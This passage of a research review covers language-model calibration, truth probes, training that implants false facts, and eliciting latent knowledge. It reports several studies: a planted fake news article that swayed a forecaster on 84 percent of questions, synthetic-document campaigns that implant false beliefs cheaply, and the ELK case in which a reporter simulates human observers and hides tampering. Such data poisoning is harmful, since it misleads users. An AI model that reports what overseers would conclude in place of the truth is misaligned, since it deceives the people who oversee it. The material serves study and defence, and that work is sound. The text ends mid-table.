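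Post-trained assistants could therefore avoid these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that they often guess. They reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit at all for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its instructions may still rank an admission of ignorance below a helpful answer with mistakes in it. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. The cautious one declines the other 40 questions, and the guesser tries them all and gets 10 right. Their scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

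| Points lost per wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Nearly all the tests in the review use the first row. Developers who choose between models by such scores will choose the guesser.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t, with an instruction to answer only above that target. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right expects

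p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90 percent. A model that answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target, and otherwise declines, does best at every target without ever having to state a number. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

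### How well calibrated models are

Developers publish little about how well calibrated their models are. Calibration curves in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated but became much less so after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues reviewed ten developers' reports on later models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration figures. Their survey ends before GPT-6. The detailed evidence comes from outside researchers and mostly concerns older or smaller models.

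In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They registered their analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent accurate. They also showed the hard-easy effect, which psychologists find in people too. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles but underconfident on school-level science and reading comprehension, where they were nearly always right.

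Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It predicts the age at death and estimates the probability that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the correct probability. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. It was 34 percent for a one-year margin, when the true figure was 10 percent, and 81 percent for a twenty-year margin, when the true figure was 92 percent.

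The five models in this study that developers market as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the other six. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real ones. This is the best evidence here that a model can report a sensible probability when asked. However, the life tables may have been in the training text. Estimating a lifespan is also inherently a problem about probabilities, and it is easier than judging the chance that one's own proof contains a mistake.

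Post-training seems to cause most of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. The post-trained models, run in the chat format that users see, had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42, although their accuracy was about five percentage points higher. Running the post-trained models without the chat format removed only a small part of the increase.

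They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on the method of asking. Part of this gap could be reasonable, since the model normally chose the answers in its turn, and it chooses better than chance. Presenting the model's answers as the user's improved calibration. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, three of which are always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration.

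### Internal and stated confidence

A model that states the wrong probability may still represent the right one internally. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for it in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its actual success rate on that question. They then trained a linear probe to predict the success rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated with the success rate at 0.80 across groups of questions.

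Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model states when asked only to rate its chances. The two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, so they are nearly perpendicular. They conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to succeed but fails to use this when it states its confidence.

Ying and colleagues' work on truth directions shows that two probes can be almost perpendicular and still rank most activations alike, so the angle between them needs careful interpretation. Miao and Ungar partly guarded against this problem by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found the sets about as far apart as random ones. But when they computed the directions from differences of means, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same response.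 How closely the two signals agree thus depends on the prompt and the method of measurement.

The direction for stated confidence does affect what the model states. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B gave an average confidence of 65 percent. Steering in one direction raised it to 99 percent, and steering in the other lowered it to 23. Miao and Ungar used this for a repair. The first probe estimates the chance of success on a question, and the researchers look up how much steering produces that number on average. The model then rates its confidence under that amount of steering, in a separate run from the one in which it solves the problem. The table gives the ECE in percentage points:

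| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The improvement is large, but all the information in the steered number comes from the probe, so the researchers could have displayed the probe's estimate directly. The repair shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model can use it unaided. Because the probe reads the activations before the model answers, it estimates how well the model does on similar questions and can't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

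Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals in five small Qwen2.5 models: stated confidence, a probe's output, and how far ten sampled answers to the same question agree. Stated confidence and the probe's output had a correlation of only 0.086. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would agree, not whether the model would be right, so this figure is easy to misread. After they recalibrated the signals separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83, but mostly because some sets are harder than others and both signals reflected this.

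A stronger result is that the models' stated confidence was barely consistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the three were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering was worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet they passed on 27 percent of those same questions, and no single probability could justify both responses.

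The study also supplies a real case of good calibration with little content. On 842 questions with all three signals, the models were right 28 percent of the time:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Once recalibrated, it usually stays close to the average success rate. Agreement among answers is the most informative of the three, but it takes ten times as much computation. It can also miss a misconception that the model has learned, because the model may repeat it in all ten answers.

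### Forecasting

Forecasting is the cleanest test of calibration. If a question is about an event after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorised the answer, and the outcome, rather than an expert, largely determines which answer is correct. Someone still has to word the question and judge whether the forecast matches the result.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, cite recent work in which language models rival or surpass human forecasters. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast from news articles. Its stated confidence was fairly accurate below 50 percent and much too high above it. Forecasts it made with 93 percent confidence came true 70 percent of the time, and those made with 75 percent confidence came true only 44 percent. A probe on the model's activations was better calibrated, with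 an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

The probe and the model's stated confidence were equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each. The evidence that this model has knowledge it does not report is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The probe's only advantage was that its probabilities were better scaled, and one could probably get much of the same benefit from a table of past results that replaces a stated confidence of 93 with 70 and one of 75 with 44. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that nobody had trained for this task. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.69 for stated confidence, so the model's activations contained information missing from its stated probabilities.

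Training can make a model's stated confidence reflect some of this information. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method that adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer, so that a confident error is penalized more than a cautious one. They also used a related method to train a model to state calibrated confidence on mathematics. On harder competition problems, after a standard correction, the model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than a probe's, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was still better at picking out the right answers.

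One of their experiments exposes a weakness in this view. They inserted a single fabricated news article, written by another model, into the material for each of 489 forecasting questions. The forecaster went along with the fabrication on 84 percent of them. It nearly always cited the article openly, but it treated any plausible article as strong evidence. A forecaster can be well calibrated on ordinary news and become badly overconfident when someone plants a false report. Its calibration can be relied on only while its evidence stays as reliable as it was during testing, and a model needs some way of judging sources to notice when that changes.

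### Calibration to a faulty answer key

The most serious objection is that "right 80 percent of the time" depends on what counts as right. Hu and colleagues define correctness by a checker or an oracle that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outside mathematics and code, the checker is usually an answer key that people wrote, so a model can only be calibrated to that key.

Suppose the answer key for a calibration test of 100 questions contains ten errors. A model that reproduces the key exactly, with complete confidence, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, although ten of its answers are false. Another model that gets all 100 questions right, also with complete confidence, is scored as overconfident by ten percentage points. If the errors in the key are random, they do little harm, because no model can predict them and training on them only makes a model a little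 too cautious. Shared misconceptions are worse, because a model can learn to predict them. A model calibrated to the geology textbooks of 1930 would have given continental drift a very low probability, and tests of the time would have scored that as correct.

The best reply is to use events as the answer key wherever possible. Wegener expected Greenland to move by metres a year, and his opponents expected it not to move at all. Both could have put probabilities on what later surveys would find, and the measurements would then have counted against both, whatever the textbooks said. Many accepted claims can be turned into forecasts, such as whether another laboratory will be able to replicate a published result. A good record on such forecasts is some reason to trust a model, regardless of whether it agrees with experts.

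This answers the objection for claims whose consequences people will eventually observe. For other claims, we have to assume that calibration carries over from questions with known outcomes, but probes for correctness often fail to transfer between distant subjects. Even within forecasting, the expected calibration error of Sarfati and colleagues' probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140 when the questions came from a different news source.

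## Whether training favours truth over consistent falsehood

The proposals so far all work only if training favours truth. A truth direction is useful only if it tracks what is true rather than what the training text repeats. A model needs some true claims to check sources against, and its confidence is useful only if it assigns higher probability to true claims than to false ones. The usual argument that training favours truth is that true statements are consistent with each other because they describe the same world, while mistakes vary and often conflict.

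### Why agreement can point to truth

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, describes three dubious witnesses to a robbery. The first says that John was at the scene, the second that he has a gun, and the third that he transferred a large sum to his bank account shortly afterwards. Each statement is weak evidence alone, but it would be a strange coincidence if three unreliable people had invented stories that fit together so well. Philosophers call this kind of fit coherence.

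Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that he is guilty is 30 percent. It rises to 62 percent if two independent witnesses name him, and to 86 percent if three do. But if the witnesses are only guessing, and so are right 10 percent of the time, the probability stays at 10 percent however many of them name him. The philosopher C. I. Lewis concluded in 1946 that coherence can amplify the credibility reports already have, but can't create it.

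Now suppose that the witnesses who don't name the culprit have all agreed to blame David, who is innocent. Two witnesses will both name the culprit 9 percent of the time and both name David 49 percent of the time. When their answers match, anyone who trusts them will accuse David 84 percent of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two traditional objections to the idea that coherence justifies belief. A set of beliefs can be coherent without any connection to the world, and for any coherent set there may be another, just as coherent, that contradicts it. Olsson points out that a good novel may be more coherent than reality. Bovens and Hartmann's *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* argues that even if the sources are independent and partly reliable, no ranking of sets of information by coherence can guarantee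 that the more coherent set deserves more belief, other things being equal.

A language model in pre-training learns from millions of statements but can't check them against the world. Whether it favours the truth may therefore depend on whether the errors in those statements are random or consistent with each other. Ravfogel and colleagues couldn't test this with their toy model of how truth directions emerge, because they assumed that errors are random.

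### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency alone could not lead the models to favour the truth.

In one version of the training text, the errors were random. The correct simplification of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and a random slip in one step might give 2x + 11. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so the errors were consistent with one another. For example, the text might always replace a(b + c) with ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

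The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. This overstates the model's preference for truth when the errors are random. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, which was the average here, and the model has no preference for truth. It gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among the 12 errors, at about 4 percent each. The correct solution is then twelve times as probable as any single error, although the 12 errors together are exactly as probable as the correct solution.

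Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could produce:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many forms the errors take. The table compares the two measures, in percent:

| Parameters | Correct solution beats one random error | Share against all random errors | Share against a consistent false rule |
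|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Every model strongly prefers the truth to random errors by the usual measure. Only the largest model does by the corrected measure, and its advantage is 9 percentage points instead of 37. The share at that size was nearly the same, 59.4 percent, on a second collection of problems from a different program.

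Small models assign probability to solutions that never occurred in the text, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems without errors, the correct solution had a share of 99.7 percent in the largest model but only 64.1 percent in the smallest.

The correct solution had no advantage at any size over solutions that followed the consistent false rules. Its share was slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and a shorter text tends to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

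When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones, the effect also depended on whether the errors followed a consistent false rule or were random. When 80 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 90 percent of pairs. This comparison is fair because the rule allows only one wrong solution. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36 percent, well above its 20 percent frequency.

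Krestnikov also found no bias towards truth in models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the paragraphs were original, and the other half had consistent substitutions, with "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". Given both versions of a new paragraph, the models assigned a higher probability to the original only 46 to 49 percent of the time.

### Predictable errors and the compression explanation

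Krestnikov designed these experiments to test an explanation based on compression. The pre-training loss also measures how much storage a text would need if encoded using the model's predictions. The correct rules of algebra are short, and a model that has learned them can reproduce thousands of solutions. Random errors follow no rule, so the model has to memorise each one. A consistent false rule takes as little storage as the true one, which would explain why models don't favour either.

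If the compression explanation were right, a false system that takes more storage should lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov tested this prediction twice, and it failed both times. In the first test, each problem in the text was solved with a false rule picked at random from a set. Going from one rule to two raised the simple pairwise score from 47 to 79 percent, but the share of the correct solution barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. An earlier version of the paper presented the pairwise jump as its main evidence for the compression explanation, a claim Krestnikov has now withdrawn.

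The second test used a single false rule that adds an amount from a fixed list to the first multiplication in a solution. A longer list takes more storage, but the correct solution's share in the 86-million model was 55.6 percent with 1 amount, 51.9 percent with 4, 52.6 percent with 16 and 51.3 percent with 64. The rule with one amount was an exception to the main result, because it is perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution's share was above 50 percent at every model size. This may be because the rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the later steps correct, but nobody has established the cause.

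A further experiment suggests that what counts is whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers the same and changed how the training text chose among them. The table gives the correct solution's share in percent for two larger models:

| How the text chooses the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
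| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models fail to learn | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| From the last digit of one number, which the models partly learn | 43.4 | 43.7 |

An error that follows a pattern too complicated for the model to learn has the same effect as a random error. Once the model can learn which error appears, the correct solution's share falls from about 5 percentage points above an even split to about 7 below.

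The fall below 50 percent is harder to interpret than the loss of the advantage. In the 474-million model, the correct solution still had a 65 percent share against the wrong answer that the text used. The rest of the probability was on other wrong answers, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic without favouring the false system. The training texts also contained different problems, some of which may have been easier to learn from.

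All these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones were trained on less than half of their training text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Nothing else in the mathematical texts depended on the answers, so the false rules had no further consequences that could conflict with other text. This is seldom true of false claims in ordinary text. The claim that the Earth is flat, for example, conflicts with other writers' accounts of time zones, flight routes and satellites.

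Still, many falsehoods in ordinary text are consistent, such as the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains and other popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A 2021 study found that language models repeat these misconceptions, and Krestnikov describes the experiments with consistent rules as a controlled version of that finding.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 passages of European Union law that the authorities had published with a mistake and later corrected. Among the answers that clearly matched one version, 45 percent matched the erroneous one, which is close to chance. Shown both versions without labels, the four larger models mostly chose whichever came second. When labels and dates identified the original and the correction, the five models chose the corrected version 92.9 percent of the time. The models may have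 learned neither version, so this is weaker evidence about training than Krestnikov's. But it does show a case where coherence cannot identify the valid version, because both versions of a legal passage can make sense and only the official correction determines which applies.

### Implanting false facts

These experiments measured which answer a model assigns a higher probability. A model could still represent a falsehood as false while predicting that people will write it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether consistent false text also changes a model's internal truth signal.

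They used Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model that already knew a great deal about the world. For each false fact, they first wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They continued Llama's training on these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false facts of four kinds:

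| Kind | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before it ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

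A model might learn to repeat a sentence without otherwise treating it as true, so Slocum and colleagues tested how far a model trained on false facts would rely on them. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A model that had absorbed the false fact should use it in all three tasks without a reminder. They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and having a second model argue against it over four turns.

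The implanted facts mostly survived these challenges, except for the egregious falsehoods. The trained models often produced counterarguments that cited details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In a test on another model, Qwen3-32B, at most about 10 percent of the reasoning texts switched from one version of a fact to the other. One text mentioned 350°F as common advice but concluded with 450°F.

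Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts outside the egregious class, the probe labelled the implanted falsehood true and the real fact false, in line with the new documents.

A persuasive prompt had much the same effect on the probe, but models that had only read the prompt often gave up the false claim when challenged. A probe can therefore label a claim "true" because of what the model has just read, without any lasting change in what the model treats as fact. This also complicates research on lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt researchers intend as a reason to lie may change what the model represents as true.

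The researchers then made the probe's task easier by training it to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The method found no direction that separated these missed falsehoods from real knowledge.

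Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected the style of the invented documents that taught the model the claim, rather than any disbelief in it. These documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed.

The false claims that were hard to implant were mostly those that contradict much other knowledge. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. The probability the original model gave a false claim also predicted how well training would implant it, with an R² of about 0.6 on most tests. Existing knowledge therefore offers some protection, but least against plausible falsehoods.

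Each false fact was supported by thousands of new documents, while the truth was supported only by what the model had already learned, so the experiment did not test the two on equal terms. Implanting a false fact usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. That is far more than most false claims receive in a short time, though an organised campaign could produce that many cheaply with a language model. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of the full 40,000 documents at between $16 and $80 per fact.

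The researchers put a notice on each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and in another version they listed the false parts. These warnings weakened only the egregious beliefs. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but it learned from them anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that a model can learn to discount text with a certain tag, but only after training in which that tag had predicted errors. Unlike the warnings, an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true did work. When the training examples were conversations containing this instruction, the model did not treat the fact as true once the instruction was gone.

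Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get similar results without new training for each fact. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked slot before each document. They then put a new false fact in the slot and asked the model questions. They counted an answer as a success only if it agreed with the false fact and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

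They also looked for signs that the model still registered the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the middle-layer activations make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the slot held a false fact. In the trained model, these words appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts.

The implanted belief was shallower than what Slocum and colleagues produced. The model abandoned it more often when a user pushed back, and egregious falsehoods were again hard to implant. The new facts came from the same program as the training facts, which probably helped. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the false fact without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this stage may only have taught the model to stop citing its source, since the reward was nearly the same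 as their measure of belief.

### What could break the tie

Philosophers who value coherence usually answer the traditional objections by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Something similar could help a model. If two accounts of the world are equally coherent, an observation will favour the one that predicts it better, however many documents support the other.

The effect can be large under Bayes' rule. Suppose the two accounts start at even odds, and the true one gives an experimental result a probability of 90 percent while the false one gives it 30 percent. Each independent experiment with that result multiplies the odds in favour of the true account by 3, so five of them raise the odds to 243 to 1. Another 40,000 documents that assume the false account would not change the odds if people were just as likely to write them whichever account was true.

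Reasoning for longer does not provide this kind of evidence. The model that settled on 450°F had plenty of opportunity to reason, but it had no results from baking a cake. Making a model's answers more consistent does not provide such evidence either. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods that do this have matched training on correct labels, which suggests that pre-trained models do tend to favour true answers on the questions tested. But these methods measure coherence using the probabilities the pre-trained model assigns, so they would also favour any consistent falsehood it had learned.

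Pre-training text includes some second-hand reports of outcomes, such as burnt cakes, failed experiments and museums that turned out to be closed. These reports are harder to predict from a false account of the world. This is probably why egregious falsehoods were hard to implant. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with what people have written about orbits, while few texts would be different if Roman concrete absorbed methane.

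In Krestnikov's experiments, adding steps that checked the answers against other kinds of problem raised the pairwise score against a consistent false rule from 47 to 71 percent in the smallest model, and from 51 to 61 percent in the largest. This result is only suggestive, because Krestnikov did not measure the summed share and the pairwise score exaggerated the effect elsewhere.

Tasks with checkable answers test a model against the world more directly. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 10 for 2 × (3 + 4), but a program that does the sum will return 14. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code scores a model by such results, so it would penalise the rule whenever it led to a wrong answer, whatever the training text contained. Experiments could extend this to chemistry or engineering, and forecasts to events after the training data ends. As with calibration, the results have to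 come from the world and not from an answer key written by people who accept the false rule.

It's less clear whether a model that learns from outcomes in one area becomes better at rejecting consistent falsehoods in another. One reason for doubt is that probes for correct answers often fail to transfer from general knowledge to mathematics. There are also many claims that no experiment can settle. A laboratory can test whether concrete absorbs methane, but a model has to rely on reports to learn whether Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Plausible false events were what the probes most often failed to distinguish from real knowledge.

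## Reading the truth signal where people cannot check the answer

Experiments and forecasts can correct a model only where somebody eventually sees the outcome. People also want to know things that nobody can check, such as whether a very long program contains a hidden fault, or whether a plan too complicated for anyone to follow will do what it seems to do. An internal truth signal would be most valuable there. But researchers identify the signal by its agreement with known answers, and a signal that tracks something other than truth could agree with all of those answers too.

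### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

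Some action sequences lead to footage of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera. People who see only the footage will approve of both. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

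The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" A truth probe is a very simple reporter. Researchers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into an answer. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

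| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Gone | In the vault |

If each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99 percent, each has a loss of −log(0.99), or about 0.01, on every case in the first three rows. The reporters differ only in the last row, which people would label wrongly.

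Mistakes in the labels can give the human simulator a lower training loss than the direct translator. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training cases have the wrong label because people always miss one kind of fake. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes, so its average loss stays at 0.01. The direct translator has a loss of −log(0.01), or 4.6, on each of the 20, which raises its average to 0.10.

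Christiano and colleagues considered collecting better labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This would produce correct labels for some cases that deceive an observer. But a reporter could still match these labels by simulating an ideally careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then fail on tricks that only a more capable system could devise.

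### A fix and its counterexample

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) sorts most of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each.

One winning proposal would require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Over ten attempts, the robber raises the screen in one second, then half a second, and so on, and only the tenth is fast enough to fit between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer to both. The human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then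 switches to "in the vault". Researchers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer changes a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

The counterexample is a predictor that does not represent similar situations by similar activations. If it stored its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting "not" would barely change the list but would reverse the facts. The direct translator's answer would have to change abruptly, and the human simulator might well be the smoother of the two. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation does not clearly help, because small differences in the world can have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

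Nobody has shown that real predictors work like this. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method as soon as one plausible case defeats it, because it wants methods that keep working however capable models become. Its counterexamples are good evidence that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but much weaker evidence about what ordinary training tends to produce.

### What the theorems rule out

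*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to restate the problem. These are networks of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before deciding, and an arrow from a variable to the reward means that the reward depends on it.

In their example, a model reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can estimate it. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. They can reward an answer about sunshine only for matching their own inference.

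The diagrams also allow an exact definition of honesty. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every other possible value z,

P(Y = y given what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = z given what the agent observes)

where P comes from the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. That makes rewarding true answers look like a way of training for honesty.

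Two further theorems show how training can fail to produce an honest agent. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest reward then reproduces the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, like an engineer who labels every training program correctly but would miss a subtler fault. A training method that selects agents only by their training results may then produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts instead of an agent that answers honestly.

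That second result is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. A training method that favours neither of two agents may produce either one, but the result doesn't establish how often it will produce each. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The theorem is still useful because it narrows the search to methods that rely on something besides rewards for behaviour, such as a bias towards simple solutions or an inspection of the model's internal states. The proofs also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, but a real predictor might have nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond".

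### An interpretation that makes the teacher right

The essay *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* uses mathematical logic to describe a further difficulty, which remains even when internal states can be inspected. To report what a predictor represents, a reporter needs something like a dictionary that pairs words with parts of the predictor's activations. Training on a teacher's answers rewards any dictionary that makes those answers true, whether it pairs "diamond" with the activations that represent the diamond or with those that represent whatever looks like a diamond on camera. A reporter using the second pairing would translate the predictor's state faithfully and still answer "in the vault" when the thief has left a perfect fake.

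Such dictionaries are easy to find. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. If the activations for 4,000 statements are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe can fit any labels for those statements, even random ones. Researchers guard against this by testing on new statements and penalising large weights. These precautions remove accidental dictionaries but not one based on what people can see, because that one agrees with every correct label people can supply.

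The essay proposes training the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a part of a network represents by studying how it operates. The reporter would then learn from the network's structure as well as from the teacher's opinions about the vault. It would also copy any systematic mistakes those researchers made.

### Elicitation with easy labels or none

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how existing methods cope when human labels are unavailable for the task itself. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and had them judge claims without any written reasoning. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels at all. Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels only from a much simpler task. These were the main methods:

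| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
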